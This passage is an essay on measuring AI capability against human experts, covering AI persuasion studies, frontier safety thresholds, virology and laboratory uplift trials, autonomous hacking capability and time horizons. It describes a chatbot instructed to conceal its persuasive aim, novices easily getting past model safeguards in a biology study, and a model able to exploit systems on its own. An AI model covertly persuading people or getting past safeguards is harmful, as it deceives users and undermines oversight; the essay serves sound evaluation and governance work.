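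Neither experiment recruited experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did, and built their human baselines with unusual care. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were free to practise, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers measured each group's effect against a chat about something unrelated to politics:

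| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual debater or layperson had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

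Typed conversation between strangers suits a language model, so canvassers might do better on a doorstep. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared.

Other results are more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies found models at least as persuasive as people and others found them less so, and attributes much of the variation to the setting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive, but the methods that increased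 persuasiveness also made models less accurate. Changed opinions do not always lead to changed behaviour, though *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too.

### Does persuasion survive disclosure?

Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and in the 2026 study Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants which it was. The models might therefore have been persuasive partly because people took them for human.

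One part of the 2026 study suggests otherwise. The AI normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, people rated it 7.5 points more humanlike on a scale of 0 to 100, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, enough to cancel its lead over the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which probably explains the fall. Seeming more humanlike may still have helped a little, but less than the extra information did.

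A cleaner test changes only what people believe about the speaker. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, either labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human policy expert, or unlabeled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people's attitudes changed.

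*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in conversation. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief they held, and the researchers introduced it as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. "Expert" only implies a human, and 21% of the people in that group suspected an AI, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

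In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when they believed they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they believed it was a human. The researchers had expected people to be more open to a machine because it might seem impartial, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

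Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. This makes sense for measuring what successful passing adds, but the two groups are no longer strictly random. If the doubters changed their minds only as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would cut the human label's advantage from about six points to four. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the speaker's identity matters more for health, where people have more at stake, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. Their study differs from Boissin and colleagues' in both topic and date, so either explanation could be right.

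The best evidence that persuasion doesn't require passing comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, on issues where earlier chatbots had been persuasive:

- With no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100.
- With a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, it rose by 13.1 points.
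- With a notice that also revealed the chatbot's aim and its instructions, including one to conceal that aim, it rose by 6.3 points.

The AI notice made little difference because people already knew. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. This chatbot would have failed almost any imitation test, yet it changed people's opinions about as much as the AI that beat the debaters. Its hidden purpose mattered far more than the fact that it was an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the related result that people who think a model is politically slanted find it less persuasive.

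*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that older studies often found people more sceptical of text labelled as AI-generated. But some of those studies asked readers which argument they preferred or how persuasive it seemed. A reader can rate an argument lower because a machine wrote it and still change their opinion after reading it.

Most of an AI's persuasive effect seems to remain when people are told they are talking to an AI, so a Turing test doesn't measure it. The watermark Dennett proposes would not have protected the people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, who already knew they were talking to an AI.

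### Matching the test to the harm

Knowing that the speaker is an AI may weaken the effect of companionship more than the effect of an argument. Boissin and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people feel heard, but less so once they knew it was AI. Jones and Bergen worry that people will spend more and more time with imitations of human company, which would give influence to whoever controls the imitations. Someone who knowingly chooses an artificial companion may face that risk too. Neither an imitation test nor a comparison with experts would measure it, so testers would have to follow users over time.

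For the other harms, the choice of test depends on whether the victim has to be mistaken about who is speaking:

| Harm | Imitation test | Comparison with skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Fake crowds of reviewers or citizens, and the loss of trust they cause | yes, with ordinary judges | no |
| Posing as a relative or colleague to be let into a conversation | yes, with judges who know the person | no |
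| Fraud that depends on a false identity | yes | yes, with skilled persuaders |
| Covert political influence | yes | yes, with campaigners or debaters |
| Open political persuasion, selling or fundraising | no | yes, with professionals in that work |

Measuring the risk of fraud requires testing both how often a model passes as human and how well it persuades, because its success rate is the product of the two. Suppose people take a model for human in 70% of conversations and it persuades 10% of those people to pay, while people who suspect it never pay. It succeeds in 7% of its attempts. A human swindler whom nobody suspects and who persuades 8% of people succeeds slightly more often, although a test of persuasion alone would rank the model higher. Testers can't stage real frauds, but they can use a harmless substitute, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the £1 bonus.

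To measure how much passing as human adds to covert influence, testers can run the same persuasion experiment twice, once presenting the AI as a person and once disclosing that it is an AI. The difference between the results was close to zero in Boissin and colleagues' conversations and about six points in Ballot and colleagues', so testers would have to measure it separately for each subject on which they expect a campaign.

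## Does matching experts make a model dangerous?

The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Many of these thresholds refer to people, but they don't always compare the model's performance with that of experts, as a test with an expert baseline does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help once connected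 to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified sufficient safeguards.

Except for the automated laboratory criterion, these thresholds depend on uplift, not on whether a model outscores experts on tests of knowledge. A model could outscore every virologist and remain below High if novices couldn't use its answers.

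OpenAI compares the model itself with experts when the worry is that people will lose control of it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the earlier wording for novices and experts in biology. For loss of control, the framework places a model in the second of three tiers if its impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long, complex tasks, and in the third if it is superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects. This difference makes sense because someone who wants a biological weapon has to make it, with or without advice, whereas a model acting on its own isn't limited by a user's lack of skill.

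The uplift thresholds are hard to apply because they don't include numbers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Other companies have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI may soon change its thresholds, since it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

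### Models against virologists

The best-known comparison between models and experts on a dangerous subject is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. They left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be right one time in 16 on a four-statement question and one time in 1,024 on a ten-statement question.

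Expert virologists set the human baseline by answering questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. They averaged about 22%. Götting and colleagues found that the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

Newer models do better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gave results for 13 models with freely downloadable weights, on the 107 questions in the latest version that don't require images. Experts scored 21.1%, Beam scored 52%, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so Beam's lead over the experts is too large to be luck, but the order of the top few models could be.

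The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look larger than the difference in knowledge. Suppose a question has seven statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. The chance of getting the whole question right is then:

- 0.81⁷ ≈ 23% for someone who is right about 81% of the statements
- 0.91⁷ ≈ 52% for someone who is right about 91% of them

On these assumptions, Beam makes about half as many mistakes as the virologists. That is a big advantage, but it doesn't mean the virologists were ignorant of most of the material.

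In 2025, models beat experts less consistently on tests of finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, above the experts' 38.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% on ProtocolQA, slightly below the experts' 79.0%. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered both this kind of troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge. It concluded that most of the models it assessed might already be in its "yellow zone" for biology and chemistry, where developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict release, but that confirming this would require more detailed study.

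Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found a similar split at OpenAI. They trained the company's model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to find out what a skilled attacker could do with it. The model overtook the experts on a set of long written answers but still fell short at debugging protocols, even though part of the training targeted that task.

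### Above the experts, below the threshold

Developers don't treat outscoring experts as proof that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology, although the model scored about twice as high as the virologists.

Beam also beat the expert reference scores on three more biology tests, by 61% to 31% on one about human pathogens, 48.5% to 33% on one about molecular biology, and 37.9% to 14% on one about advanced research problems. Even so, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because it defines a Limited model as one that doesn't materially increase the threat relative to comparable models that anyone can already download. All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test, and the worst scored 48.3%, so Beam could be far above the experts without standing out from the other models.

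This is a reasonable way to decide on a single release, because keeping Beam private would not remove the other twelve models. But it doesn't show that Beam is harmless. Companies could each release a slightly more capable model than the last and correctly rate it as Limited. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

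### Giving novices the models

A more direct way to measure uplift is to give novices a task and let only some of them use AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this with eight sets of written and computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Everyone could search the internet, but only the treatment group could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

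| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Beam alone, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 48.5% |

Beam's scores come from Reflection AI, which used later versions of the virology and pathogen tests, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

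With AI, people who knew little biology outscored virologists on virology. Overall, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The written tests also had few participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices. But the gap on the virology test is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

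The novices usually did worse than the models would have done alone. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices using them, even though the novices could have copied the exact questions into a chat window. About 83% of the novices tried to check the models' output. Checking is usually a good habit, but it can lower the score of someone who can't tell which answer is wrong.

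AI made no clear difference on one virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. This was probably because everyone had received the scientific paper on which the task was based. How much a model helps depends on what people could have found without it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do the physical work. They ran a randomised trial for the organisation Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. All first had four hours of training in using AI. They then assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind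 and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no methods, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

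| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 means that the AI group did better. Almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks, and the AI group did slightly worse. The AI group's clearest advantage was in cell culture, which it also completed about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding those who missed sessions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

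Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few of them finished. The 1.42 in the table comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing how few people had finished. It gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind and a best estimate of about 40% more successes.

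The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with a success rate of about 2% to 17% with AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial was too small. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

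### Where the experts' advantage goes

Several of the models in the trial could probably beat a virologist on a written virology test, as o3 had. Hong and colleagues suggest why that ability helped the novices so little.

Some of the necessary skill is physical. A model can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but people have to learn the hand movements and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

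Models may also give novices worse answers than they give on tests. Experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, or what to ask next when a reply doesn't work. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave a model a picture. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so too little use doesn't seem to have been the problem.

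The tests also leave out some of the work. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often. An expert would catch many of these mistakes, so the same model might help a trained biologist much more than a novice. Because the trial recruited only novices, it gives no evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns experts.

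The time allowed may explain some of the difference between results on the written tasks and in the laboratory. As an invented example, suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, and one novice in ten has the skill. In a short test of planning, AI might raise the share of people with a sound plan from 5% to 28%. Given 156 hours, perhaps 70% would find one on the internet and 90% with AI. The share who succeed in the laboratory would then be 7% without AI and 9% with it, despite the more than fivefold difference on the short test. But the novices without AI in Zhang and colleagues' study hardly improved over the hours they had, so weeks of trial and error may matter more than extra searching.

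Real weapons work would be harder than the trial in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined group might spend more than eight weeks on the work, and could use software built to guide them or newer models made for biology.

### When the model does the work

The gap between knowing how to do harm and doing it is smaller in hacking, because a model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself. Its users need no laboratory skills and may not even need to understand what it is doing.

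Testers can grade hacking tasks by the experience that people would need to solve them. Wallace and colleagues sorted challenges from hacking competitions into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, keeping the professional ones for the final test. This gives a rough human comparison without recruiting anyone. They also used five simulated computer networks, in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. They had no measured human baseline but expected a security professional to be able to break into all five networks and solve most of the competition challenges.

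A label such as "professional" is a weaker reference point than a measured score, because the people who enter a competition may be much better or worse than its name suggests. The competition challenges are also short, and even the simulated networks are simpler than a large company's. For these reasons, Wallace and colleagues treat a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for attacks, but don't treat a good result as proof that it has reached High. The inference from a poor result is sound only if the testers drew out the model's best performance and attacks require the skills they tested.

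OpenAI tightened controls on its model Astra before confirming that it had reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, based on its own tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky behaviour wherever it acted as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

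A model meets the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many real systems on its own, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Neither condition involves uplift to novices or experts, so a trial of what novices can do with Astra would have added little. In hacking, a model that matches the best human attackers on realistic tasks is dangerous for that reason alone, unless something prevents people from using it.

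### Should beating experts trigger safeguards?

In biology, where people still do most of the physical work, it's less clear what a developer should do when a model outperforms experts. One view is that developers should treat this as an early warning and add safeguards straight away. The other is that they should base their decisions on uplift trials, because only those come close to measuring harm.

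The main argument for using written tests as an early warning is that they are fast. A developer can run one on every new model, and Reflection AI ran its test three times on each of 13 models. The results of Active Site's trial appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last participants finished, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. A company that waited for a trial like this before adding safeguards would have to delay its model for most of a year or release it without them.

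One of the two possible mistakes also costs far more than the other. Suppose safeguards on a model cost $10 million in engineering and lost business, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an expected $10 billion of harm. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in a thousand. OpenAI reasons roughly this way when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. It also states that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that the model has reached it.

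Defenders of uplift trials can reply that once every new model beats the experts, a comparison with them can't show which models are more dangerous. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. In Reflection AI's own safety test, for example, Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests. Safeguards don't always prevent much, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the people using AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

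The laboratory trial partly supports this view. Experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of people who completed the core tasks, and it didn't. They may have expected this partly because the models did so well on tests, and a developer who relies on test results could make the same mistake.

Trials become outdated quickly, though. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Trials are also expensive. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $450,000, not counting staff, materials and a secure laboratory. A trial large enough to detect a doubling reliably would need about four times as many people, and by the time it ended, many users would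 again have replaced the models it tested.

Smaller trials are quicker, and developers have acted on them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's models notably helped novices plan the acquisition of biological weapons in the company's own trials, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. A trial that small can detect only a very large effect, so finding no effect offers little reassurance.

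The early-warning view seems right about when to act, because safeguards are fairly easy to relax later and a released model can be impossible to take back, especially if anyone can download it. But beating virologists on a written test is poor evidence that novices can now make a weapon, and a developer that adds safeguards because of such a result should say that it is acting on a possibility. Trials are better suited to deciding whether to keep, strengthen or remove the safeguards.

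To remove them, a developer would have to decide how much uplift it could accept and then show that the true figure was probably lower. A trial that found no significant effect would not be enough. The upper limit in Active Site's trial was a 2.62-fold increase in novices' success, which would somewhat reassure a company willing to accept a tripling, at least about 2025 models, but not one that considered a doubling too dangerous. OpenAI's thresholds don't specify an acceptable level of uplift, so even a much larger trial might not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

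## What can models be measured against once they outperform experts?

Once every model beats the experts, as on Reflection AI's pathogen test, the experts' scores no longer help tell models apart. Testers can still rank the models by raw score, but only if the answer key, which experts write, is right.

### Errors in the experts' answers

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Contributors often took a problem they had solved for a recent paper and changed some of its conditions, so that nobody could look up the answer. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. But they doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so a human baseline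 would be hard to make.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of about $2.33 per question. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. It missed only a puzzle that asks for the equation behind a given curve, which none of the five models solved.

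A faulty answer key can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the experts who wrote the key got four of 50 questions wrong. A model that answers all 50 correctly scores 46. A weaker model that makes the same four mistakes as the experts and answers 43 of the other 46 questions correctly scores 47.

Rechecking questions where a model's answer differs from the answer key will find some of these errors, but it will miss those where both answers are wrong in the same way. It can also favour the model whose answers prompted the check. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, auditors of the PHYBench test reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and threw out the flawed ones. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of three models, with 26.5%, to first, with 90.2%. Much of that rise was deserved, because the original grading program gave no credit for a correct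 formula written in a different form. But flawed questions that only the other two models had failed still counted against them.

Even with a corrected key, Chandra and colleagues' test hardly separates the two best models. Astra solved all 46 problems that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that all three differences favoured the same model. The test still separates weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27, and GLM 5.3, which solved 21.

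A physicist has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation before there is anything to solve. Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that Astra is a better physicist than their contributors, because in their experience models are bad at choosing questions. Experts can therefore remain a useful comparison for the rest of a job after models outperform them at one part of it.

### Better human opponents

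One option is to compare models with more skilled people. The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. Both give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so Metaculus can score them against what happens, without needing an expert to write the answers.

On yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals had given it 60% and the bots 49%, the bots would score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages for the team of bots:

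| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, because a gap of 0.26 points with this p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true gap could be about six points in either direction.

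The choice of team also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, so the best human forecasters may remain a useful standard for a while.

Professionals probably won't stay ahead of models at forecasting for long, since they took six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine the season before. On another test, ForecastBench, models have likely matched superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). There is no obvious group of better forecasters to compare models with next. Forecasting contests are also slow, because nobody can score a prediction until the outcome is known.

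### How long would the task take a person?

METR's time horizon uses people as the reference without requiring them to compete with the model. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it for a set of 228 software tasks:

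1. Software engineers attempt a task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in two hours and eight hours give a human time of four hours.
2. The model attempts the same task several times on its own, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

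ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The numbers α and β describe the model. A model with a higher α succeeds more often overall, and β is how much the left-hand side falls each time the task doubles in length. The left-hand side is zero at a 50% chance of success, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose α is 6, β is 0.75 and t is in minutes. The horizon is then 2⁸, or 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The model would have a 32% chance of success on a task twice as long, and an 80% chance on a task of about 71 minutes.

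According to METR (2026), a horizon of four hours means that a model can replace four hours of human labour half the time, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It doesn't mean that the model can work by itself for four hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

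For tasks of eight hours or more, the human times are mostly estimates. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of that length. Cost is one likely reason. At $100 an hour, four successful attempts at a 40-hour task, each by a different person, would cost $16,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $480,000, not counting people who failed or gave up. Timing people on a three-month task would also take three months, and by then models' time horizon might have nearly doubled.

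The results for recent models are correspondingly uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, cites guesses about how long tasks take humans and a shortage of tasks hard enough for the model as reasons for the uncertainty. If a model rarely fails, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate starts to drop.

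The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the human times equally does the same to the horizons. The doubling time would change more if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best engineers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

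Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's original tasks had results that a program could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal cites a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate horizons for real work at an 80% success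 rate. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while METR's chart implied roughly five hours and 11 hours. A horizon of a working week is therefore a reasonable summary of what models can do on self-contained, checkable tasks, but a poor guide to how much of an engineer's week they could take over.

### Experts who use AI

If experts working alone are too weak to compare with a new model, testers can give the experts an older model to work with. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives a language model extra training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they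 worked about 1.8 times as fast.

The uplift trials in biology compared people who had AI with people who didn't. In this design everyone has AI, so the comparison still works when hardly anyone would do the job without it. Testers can also update the baseline with each generation of models. The result is easy to use because a research manager can judge what working 1.8 times as fast is worth.

However, the 1.8 figure is relative to Opus 4.6 and doesn't show how good either team is. A speed-up on one programming task may not apply to another. The figure also depends on how well the tool is used by the experts, who might even make the results worse. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, novices using AI usually did worse than the models alone.

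Testers could check whether the expert adds anything to the team by including a third group of runs in which the new model works alone. If its results are as good as the team's, the expert is adding nothing, and the test has become a comparison between two models.

### Results that a machine can check

When a machine can check whether a result is correct, testers don't need to compare it with human performance. Mathematics has the most reliable checks. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model can write a proof in enough detail for a small program, called a kernel, to confirm that every step follows.

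On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

Computers checked it in about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that same evening that all 175,187 of its files had passed Lean's kernel, and that two kernels written independently had accepted the whole proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after confirming four things:

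- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Human judgement matters most for the formal statement, because a checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement means what people intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a claim that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this problem, because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.

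A check like this works however capable models become. No expert baseline was possible for the Riemann hypothesis because nobody had proved it, but whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on how many mathematicians could have found it.

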